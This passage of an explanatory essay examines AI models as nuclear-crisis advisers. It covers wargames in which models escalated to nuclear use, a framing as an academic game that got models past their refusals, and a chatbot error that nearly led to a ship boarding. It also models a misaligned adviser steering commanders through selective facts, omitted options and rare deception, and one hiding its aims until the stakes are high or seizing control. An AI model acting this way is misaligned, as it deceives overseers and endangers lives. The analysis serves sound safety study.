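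Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which the opponent's next move was visible, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. At the tactical threshold, they de-escalated 18 per cent of the time. The ladder had eight rungs for making concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model used any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

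### What the rules of the game rewarded

These results depend partly on how the game awarded territory. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a five-point lead won the game. A player that answered a nuclear threat by stepping down would usually lose territory at once. Real leaders who back down may also suffer losses, but they avoid a nuclear war, and avoiding one counted for little in the game. The 25 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about how governments respond to nuclear threats.

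Another rule favoured the first use of a nuclear weapon. A threat against cities, worth 850 on the ladder, counted as only 350 until one side had reached the tactical level. After that it counted in full, so a small nuclear strike made every later threat count for more. The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how many weapons the models fired, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats, not strikes.

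The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini launched by the fourth turn. The briefing gave it a strong reason to strike first, although a human adviser might have asked how anyone could be so sure.

However, the rules did not make escalation inevitable. In a scenario about alliance credibility, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns in the same scenario. These differences between models playing by the same rules are the tournament's most useful result, though 21 games are too few to measure them precisely. The effect of deadlines is less certain, because the games with deadlines also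 had different stories, as Payne acknowledges.

### Do later tests show the same pattern?

Two studies from August 2026 put models in the role of adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each escalation question asked what a named nuclear-armed state should do and offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses across all topics.

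The advice was much more restrained than the play in Payne's tournament. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. On average, they recommended either nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' nuclear policies.

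Models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would have no sign that asking again might reverse the advice. Consistent advice was not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

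Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in every English-language run, even when its side was already far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

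For some models, the language of the question mattered as much as the military situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was comfortably ahead. When Touchent kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included moral consequences that the instructions had left out. Japanese is not a general safeguard, though, because five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

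GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while holding the model fixed.

| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of a state | Reached the tactical level in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader of a state | Reached the tactical level in 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing among five options | Under 2% of answers |
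| Touchent, in English | Adviser told to win, with no retaliation possible | 100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from measuring nuclear use per game in one study and per answer in another. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. A model that almost never recommends nuclear use in a single decision can still do so at some point in a long crisis, because it makes many decisions. But nuclear use in 95 per cent of games would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision, so repetition explains only part of the difference.

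The 2024 pattern holds in part. Newer models still threaten readily, give inconsistent answers, and are highly sensitive to wording. Frequent nuclear use appears mainly in games that reward it. Both August studies used models a generation older than the leading ones of December 2026, and GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini differ too much to assume that their successors will behave the same way.

### What a simulated crisis leaves out

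In the tournament and the 2024 country simulations, models acted as heads of state or senior officials who could carry out their own choices, whereas an adviser only influences a decision. The August studies come closer to an adviser's role, but no commander received the advice, so they cannot show whether anyone would have followed it. Experiments on automation bias address that question.

Nobody had anything real at stake in these games either, and a game has no obvious way to supply the fear that helped push Kennedy and Khrushchev towards a settlement in 1962. Human players in a wargame are also safe, but they bring a lifetime of caring about what war does. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and got all nine to take part by presenting the choice as a move in an academic game. The high launch rates therefore come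 from a setting that removed one of the models' restraints, and a user could easily do the same.

The options offered can affect the advice as much as the choice of model. The scenarios of Jensen and colleagues had no option to ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. In the false alarm of November 1979, the useful advice was to check what the radar sites could see. A model that must choose among five levels of force cannot give that advice, even if it would have done so in its own words. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

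*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments to generate hypotheses, alongside history, theory and studies of people. The experiments are good at exposing weaknesses in particular models, such as GPT-5.2's change under a deadline, but poor at estimating how likely an AI adviser is to cause a real war.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it.

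According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

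Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The analyst accepted the chatbot's identification without catching the error, and the report reached the wider military without anyone comparing its central claim with the evidence. Commanders then moved people and aircraft before anyone had checked the sources. The report's familiar format apparently made matters worse by making the chatbot's guess look like conventional intelligence work. Officers have good reason to trust that format when trained people have done the work behind it, but an AI can reproduce the format without doing that work.

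Someone caught the mistake by checking evidence that the fault had not affected, which is also how the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended. Time probably helped, because preparing to board a ship leaves more room for second thoughts than the six minutes or less that a president might have after a missile warning. Staff at a nuclear warning centre might not have caught a similar mistake in time.

Accounts differ on who caught the error. Schuler credits officials who reviewed the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found that AI had generated the report. The difference matters because a review that routinely catches errors is a much better safeguard than one analyst happening to notice.

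CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its requests for comment. One source said that the episode "almost started a war", but that depends on how China would have reacted to a boarding, and it might only have protested. The account better supports the finding that an AI error passed from one analyst's query into an armed operation before anyone stopped it.

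This could happen again. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to put leading AI models in the hands of three million civilian and military staff, at every level of classification. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise judgement over it. But CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI produces.

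A superior system might never misread a ship's manifest, and if it did, people could still check its claim against documents or the cargo itself. They would find it harder to check a prediction of what the Chinese leadership would do if American forces boarded the ship. No document settles that, and an officer who doubted the prediction would have only their own weaker judgement to compare it with.

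### Could AI advice calm a crisis?

AI advice might also make war less likely. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, suggests that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", the sequences of moves and replies that lead from a crisis to a war. But Peters insists that responsible governments cannot let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Payne likewise sees simulation as a way to explore crises, since models can play thousands of games in varied settings. A military staff could use such games to learn which of its planned precautions most often provoke a dangerous reply.

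Another benefit would be correcting misperception. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and then sees the rival disperse its missiles. A rival preparing to attack would do this 90 per cent of the time. If the government assumes that a peaceful rival would do it only 5 per cent of the time, its estimate rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent.

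Suppose an adviser points out that the government raised its own alert level the day before, and that a peaceful but frightened rival would disperse its missiles half the time in response. The estimate falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.475), or about 9 per cent. The threshold was 10 per cent in the earlier example of an alert that prevents 60 per cent of the loss, so this correction alone would favour leaving the alert level unchanged instead of raising it further. All these numbers are invented.

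Language models can recognize that two sides may be misreading each other, but they do not always respond with restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that "both sides may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude described a dangerous spiral in similar terms but argued that backing down would invite pressure from rivals everywhere, and it launched a nuclear campaign.

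The models can also underestimate how far an opponent will escalate. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. But when the models underestimated an opponent, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average, roughly the distance on the escalation ladder from all-out conventional war to a demonstration nuclear explosion. Their opponents were also language models, so these figures do not show how well they would predict a human government.

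The role that a military gives the AI may therefore matter a lot. Touchent's models had to find a winning move for a leadership that expected to win, and most chose the nuclear one. A staff could instead ask the AI what else might explain a rival's behaviour and what evidence would distinguish between those explanations. Leonard Perroots did something like this without a computer during Able Archer in 1983. An AI could do it at any hour for an exhausted staff, and people could then look for the evidence. Researchers have yet to test whether this would make real commanders more restrained.

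## How far can a superior adviser move commanders, and should they follow it?

An AI adviser affects a crisis only if commanders act on its advice. Today's chatbots are more persuasive in writing than champion debaters, but experiments with soldiers have found more wariness of machines than blind trust. A superior system might overcome that wariness, and commanders would then have to decide whether to follow advice they cannot verify.

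### How persuasive is AI now?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to change their mind, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

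The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

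| Human persuaders | Attitude shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved attitudes by 13 to 14 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

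Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

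Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

That decay would offer little protection in a crisis, where a commander may act within minutes of reading the advice. It matters more for war plans and doctrine, which officers revise over years. An adviser would have to keep persuading the same people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

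Other differences make it hard to say how far commanders would move. The participants were strangers to their partners and had almost nothing at stake. Commanders know their subject, and AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). Commanders also have staff who can object, although an officer who argues against the AI's recommendation is in the same position as the debaters. However, a superior system could be more persuasive than the models in these experiments, which date from 2026 or earlier, and it might not need volume to win an argument.

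### Do officers trust machines too much?

A commander may also follow a machine without being persuaded, because it is usually right. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after an automated aid made identification errors and crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode the system and shot the plane down.

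Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch on an AI's advice. Their estimated switching rate peaked at 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent among the least familiar and 22 per cent among the most familiar.

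Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

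Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of aversion because some of the "rejections" may have come from cadets who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with. The count for the cadets was 516 rounds, close to the 524 one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

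An Israeli experiment came closer to real military work. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross tested a replica of an AI system used in targeting on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that more detailed information eliminated the gap, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

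Senior officers may also be selective about when they trust AI. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at two American war colleges about fictional military AI systems. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes. These are stated attitudes, and officers who are cautious in a survey may act differently in a crisis.

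The evidence does not support the common belief that soldiers approve whatever the screen shows, but it doesn't rule it out. Unlike the study participants, the analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 had no experimenter watching. Participants in the aircraft task could also check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide, but no commander can check a prediction about a rival government's intentions that way.

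Two findings suggest that a superior system would meet less resistance than today's tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A superior adviser would look like the consistently accurate aid. The Israeli participants also became less wary when the system explained itself. This is welcome if the explanation is honest, but a misleading explanation might reassure people just as well.

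### Facts, options and time

An adviser can steer a decision without lying by choosing which facts to report. Suppose ten radar stations watch a border, and each gives a false alarm on three quiet nights out of ten. On a quiet night, about three stations would be expected to report an alarm. To push for an alert, an adviser could pass on three genuine alarm reports and leave out the seven quiet ones, which would show that the number of alarms was normal for a quiet night.

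Economists have studied advisers that can withhold information but cannot lie, a class of models that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work published in 1981. The usual defence is to treat silence as bad news. If an adviser reports on only three of ten stations, a commander who knows there are ten can ask about the other seven and draw conclusions from a refusal. This defence fails when the commander doesn't know what evidence exists. A superior system might draw on thousands of sources, and no one on the staff could list what it had left out.

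The adviser can also choose which options to present. Suppose a rival disperses its missiles, and the adviser offers a full alert, a partial alert or no response, and describes each fairly. A cautious commander might choose the partial alert as a compromise, but might have telephoned the rival's defence ministry first if the adviser had listed that option. The omission is hard to notice because the adviser's descriptions of the listed options are accurate.

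Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that AI should create more time for nuclear decisions, but an adviser could just as easily use time up. If leaders have twelve minutes and an independent check takes five, an immediate report leaves room for two checks. Delaying the report four minutes for further analysis leaves room for only one. Reading a 2,000-word briefing would also use up about eight minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

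Officers trained to catch false statements would miss all of this. They would have to work out what was missing from the briefing, which is much harder when the adviser knows far more than they do.

### A biased adviser that has to follow a rule

A commander who knows the adviser is biased can still be swayed by it, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge, who wants the just verdict, initially sees a 30 per cent chance of guilt. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report what the investigation finds. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can win convictions in 60 per cent of cases, even though the judge fully understands what the prosecutor is doing.

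The same reasoning applies to an alert. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 0.3 chance of attack and will raise the alert only if that chance reaches 0.6, as in the earlier example of an alert that prevents a tenth of the loss. Without advice, the commander never raises it. The adviser always wants an alert. It has to follow a reporting rule that the commander knows and can verify:

- If an attack is coming, always report "danger".
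- If no attack is coming, report "danger" with probability x, and otherwise report "calm".

After a report of danger, the chance of attack is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). The adviser's best choice is the largest x that keeps this chance at 0.6 or higher. The chance is exactly 0.6 when 0.3 + 0.7x = 0.5, so x = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In 100 such crises, the results would be as follows.

| Report | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
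| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Danger", so the commander raises the alert | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| "Calm", so the commander does not | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The commander raises the alert in 50 cases out of 100, although an attack is coming in only 30. Each alert is reasonable, because 30 of the 50 danger reports are true. At that exact probability of attack, 0.6, the commander is indifferent between raising the alert and not raising it. An adviser that wanted to be sure of being followed would give 19 false warnings instead of 20. No other reporting rule can produce more alerts, because 30 real attacks can justify at most 30 / 0.6 = 50.

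The commander gains nothing from the biased adviser, which keeps the whole value of its information for itself. In the earlier example, an attack caused a loss of 100 and an alert a loss of 6. Without an adviser, the total loss over 100 crises is 30 × 100 = 3,000. With the biased adviser, it is 30 × 90 for the attacks plus 50 × 6 for the alerts, which is also 3,000. An honest adviser would reduce the total to 2,880.

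Suppose instead that the adviser wants forces to stand down. If the commander initially puts the chance of attack at 0.3, the forces will stand down even if the adviser says nothing useful, and they will be unprepared for the 30 attacks in every 100 crises. If the commander starts at 0.8 and would raise the alert without advice, the adviser has to change that decision. In 100 of these crises, 80 attacks are coming. The adviser reports "calm" in all 20 quiet cases and in just under 30 of the 80 attack cases, which keeps the chance of attack after a calm report just below 0.6. It reports "danger" in the rest.

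The commander therefore stands down about half the time, and an attack follows nearly 60 per cent of those decisions. An adviser that urges restraint is not necessarily safe, though people worried about escalation may be inclined to trust one that always sounds cautious.

Later work suggests that advice from a misaligned AI has limited value even in richer settings. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a person who guesses the answers to many yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI that wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. When the AI uses a reporting rule that is best for itself, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as they would alone. If the answers are unrelated to one another, the person does no better than without the advice.

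Real crises are more complicated than these models. The economist Tadepalli, writing about persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, doubts that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most cases. "Attack" and "no attack" leave out bluffs, exercises, broken sensors and third parties. The arithmetic shows that knowing an adviser's aims is not enough protection, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a real adviser would succeed.

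### When nothing binds the adviser

The adviser in the example gets half the alerts because the commander can rely on its reporting rule. With a superior system, the commander would have only its word that it was following the rule. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) similarly argues that present language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant information and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can check.

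Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. If the commander knows that an unbound adviser always wants an alert, its warnings carry no information. It would report danger in all 100 crises, the commander's estimate would stay at 0.3, and the commander would never order an alert. The adviser therefore does worse when it is free to say anything than when it is bound.

Most advisers want something closer to what their commander wants. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser will in effect report only which range the truth lies in. The table assumes a readiness scale from 0 to 1, where the right level for the commander is equally likely to be anywhere and the adviser always prefers a level that is higher by b. Its values come from *Truthful AI Advisors*, except for the last row, which follows from the same model.

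| Adviser's bias (b) | Number of distinct reports the commander can believe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly say only "low", meaning below 0.26, or "high". The commander then picks the middle of the range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. If the right level is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like 0.38, which is halfway between those two choices, so either report suits it equally. If the right level is lower, it prefers to say "low", and if higher, "high". The commander could not believe a more precise report, because the adviser would be tempted to exaggerate. Even a modest difference in aims therefore prevents the adviser from conveying most of what it knows.

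This is partly reassuring because the commander discounts the advice and cannot be systematically fooled. But it assumes that the commander knows the adviser's aims. With a superior system, the commander would probably have to guess them.

Suppose the earlier commander, who starts with a 0.3 probability of attack, thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the adviser is honest and a 10 per cent chance that it always reports danger. A danger report then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance of attack after hearing one is 0.3 / 0.37, or 81 per cent, so the commander raises the alert. A dishonest adviser can therefore always get an alert, whereas the adviser that had to follow a rule got one only half the time.

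The deception works as long as the commander puts the chance of dishonesty below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Repeated false warnings would eventually raise that estimate above the threshold, so the deception works best for an adviser that uses it rarely. Real people may be easier to fool than this careful commander, since Hackenburg's participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

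### When is it worth following advice nobody can verify?

Let g be the gain from following good advice, l the loss if the adviser betrays the commander, and m the chance that its aims diverge from the commander's. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

(1 − m)g > ml, which means m < g / (g + l).

If following the adviser brings a gain of g = 1 when its aims are good and a loss of l = 500 when they are bad, following it is worthwhile on average only if m, the chance that its aims are bad, is below 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. The commander would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that its aims are good. These numbers are invented, but the harm from a nuclear war could easily be 500 times the benefit of a slightly better decision.

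Most military decisions are less dangerous than that, and the limit on m rises as the possible loss falls, from about 2 per cent at l = 50 to about 17 per cent at l = 5. A commander could reasonably let a system plan fuel deliveries but not let it decide on a launch. Advice that arrives in small steps is harder to judge. Moving one submarine, replacing one communications link and standing down one squadron may each be easy to reverse, yet together they could leave a force unable to respond.

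The rule may be too strict, because it assumes that every adviser with diverging aims will betray the commander now. Such an adviser might still give good advice in most crises, because it too would lose from a war. If it would betray the commander in only one such crisis in ten, the limit on m rises from 0.2 to about 2 per cent. The higher limit helps only if the commander can guess which crisis is the exception, which is likely to be one with unusually high stakes.

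### Why a good record may not help

A long record of good advice on supplies, repairs and patrol routes is strong evidence that an adviser is competent. It may be very weak evidence about the adviser's aims, so watching it work may not be enough to learn whether it deserves trust.

Suppose a military initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its AI adviser has diverging aims. If a system with such aims would reveal them once in every 1,000 routine decisions, about 3,300 decisions without a slip would lower the estimate to 0.2 per cent. A busy headquarters could collect that many. But if the system would advise well on every routine matter and exploit its position only when the stakes were high, a clean record would be equally likely whether its aims were good or bad. The estimate would then stay at 5 per cent however many routine decisions the military observed.

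A capable system with other aims would have good reason to behave this way, because it would gain little by betraying its users over a fuel delivery and might lose its position. Even without deceit, different aims can lead to the same choice of patrol route but different decisions about whether to accept an armistice, and the difference may not show until that question first comes up.

Militaries face too few high-stakes decisions to test the adviser adequately on them. Even if failures came at random, a military would need about 1,500 such decisions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 0.2 per cent, and no military has faced that many nuclear crises. Simulated crises can provide enough cases, but they are a reliable test only if the system cannot tell them from real ones, and today's models often can.

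The system's record would still affect the people who work with it. If consistently accurate aids make users less watchful, as the experiments suggest, commanders would grow more willing each year to defer to the system without having any more evidence about its aims.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing better advice also gets people killed, though this argument can make refusal look safe. The crew of the Vincennes trusted their own judgement over a machine that was right, and killed everyone on board the airliner. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone to the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions, and so might prevent wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

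If this objection is right, the gain from good advice is larger than the earlier example assumed. That example set the gain at 1, as if commanders would do nearly as well on their own. If they instead have a 2 per cent chance of blundering into a war that counts as a loss of 500, and the adviser would prevent it, the gain is 0.02 × 500 = 10, and the limit on m rises from 0.2 per cent to about 2 per cent.

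If a blunder and a betrayal would lead to the same disaster, the size of that disaster does not affect whether commanders should follow the adviser. Let L be the loss from the disaster, m the probability that the adviser betrays them, and r the risk of a blunder that its advice removes. Following the advice is worthwhile if (1 − m)rL > mL, or m / (1 − m) < r. How terrible a nuclear war would be is therefore no argument against following the adviser, because commanders might start the same war without it. The choice depends on m and r, and nobody knows either. The false alarms of the Cold War suggest that r was not negligible, although people caught every one of them.

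However, a betrayal by the AI could be worse than a war started by mistake, because human governments can end such a war but might never recover control from a system that had used a crisis to take it. If that loss of control is ten times as bad as the war, the limit on m in the last example drops from 2 per cent back to 0.2 per cent.

Commanders also have options besides following or refusing advice. Some advice points to evidence that people can check themselves, such as "ask the northern radar station what it sees". A commander can act on that without trusting the adviser's aims, as long as the adviser doesn't control the station. The hard cases are recommendations that rest on the adviser's judgement alone and call for actions no one can undo. To follow one of these, a commander would need far better evidence about the adviser's aims than a good record can provide.

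Even advice to hold fire can be dangerous to follow, although waiting is usually reversible. A state whose missiles all sit in known silos could lose them by following such advice once, and an adviser that wanted the state disarmed would give it.

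## Can a weaker side still deter by threatening retaliation?

A rival government with a superior AI could try to destroy a state's nuclear weapons, whereas an AI adviser that wanted the state disarmed would have to persuade its commanders. Whether the threat of retaliation still protects the weaker state depends on how many of its weapons would survive a strike and how many the rival's leaders think would survive. Analysts disagree about whether AI could enable a strike that leaves none. A reliable disarming strike looks extremely hard even with much better technology, but this judgement rests on human estimates of what a superior system could do, which may be poor.

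### Why a small arsenal can be enough

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. James Fearon uses this example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to beat a country's army before it could destroy that country's cities, so the side with the larger army and economy tended to win. A nuclear missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is still intact. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but the extra ones don't protect American cities from the few North Korean warheads that might get through.

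On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy said that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but still can't make it give up what it cares about most.

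Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, but its weapons may not protect what matters less to it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate did not matter enough to Americans to risk a Russian strike on the United States. They think that if China were the first to get artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on allies, whose promises might not be credible either.

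### What would make a disarming strike worth trying?

The finance scholar David Tan gives a simple formula for the nuclear case. In Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, V is what the attacker gains from a successful strike, π is the chance of disarming the victim before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Waiting is worth roughly zero, because peace continues if nobody attacks. Striking first pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, that is, if V is above the threshold

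V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose D = 100 and I = 1. If the attack has an even chance of success (π = 0.5), the attacker would need to value victory at 102, slightly more than the damage it risks. At π = 0.9 it would need to value victory at only about 12, and at π = 0.99 at about 2. The threat of retaliation can therefore lose most of its deterrent effect while retaliation is still possible.

A high π is hard to reach because the attacker has to stop every weapon. Suppose the victim has 300 warheads, each on its own launcher, and the attacker's chance of stopping each one is independent of the others.

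| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 300 | Threshold V* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0.2% | about 43,000 |
| 99% | 5% | about 1,960 |
| 99.9% | 74% | about 36 |
| 99.99% | 97% | about 4 |

An attacker that could stop 99 warheads in 100 would still expect three out of 300 to get through. But it may be too generous to the victim to assume that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If an AI discovered a flaw common to every submarine of one class, an attacker that could find one could probably find them all. A 99 per cent chance of finding one boat might then be close to a 99 per cent chance of finding the whole fleet. One shared flaw could be more dangerous than years of gradual improvement in tracking, so a state has good reason to keep several different kinds of weapon.

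The formula also treats all retaliation as equally bad, and nuclear strategists disagree about this. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that left a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal intact would still be a disaster for the attacker. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI reduced the damage from a failed strike from 100 to 10, an attacker with only an even chance of complete success would have a threshold of 12. A state that accepts damage limitation may therefore be harder to deter.

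Political and moral costs belong in I. Winter-Levy suggests that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept an attack. If such costs raised I from 1 to 20, the threshold at π = 0.99 would rise from 2 to about 21. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) warns that these costs may fall. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands.

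### Would the rival trust its own machine?

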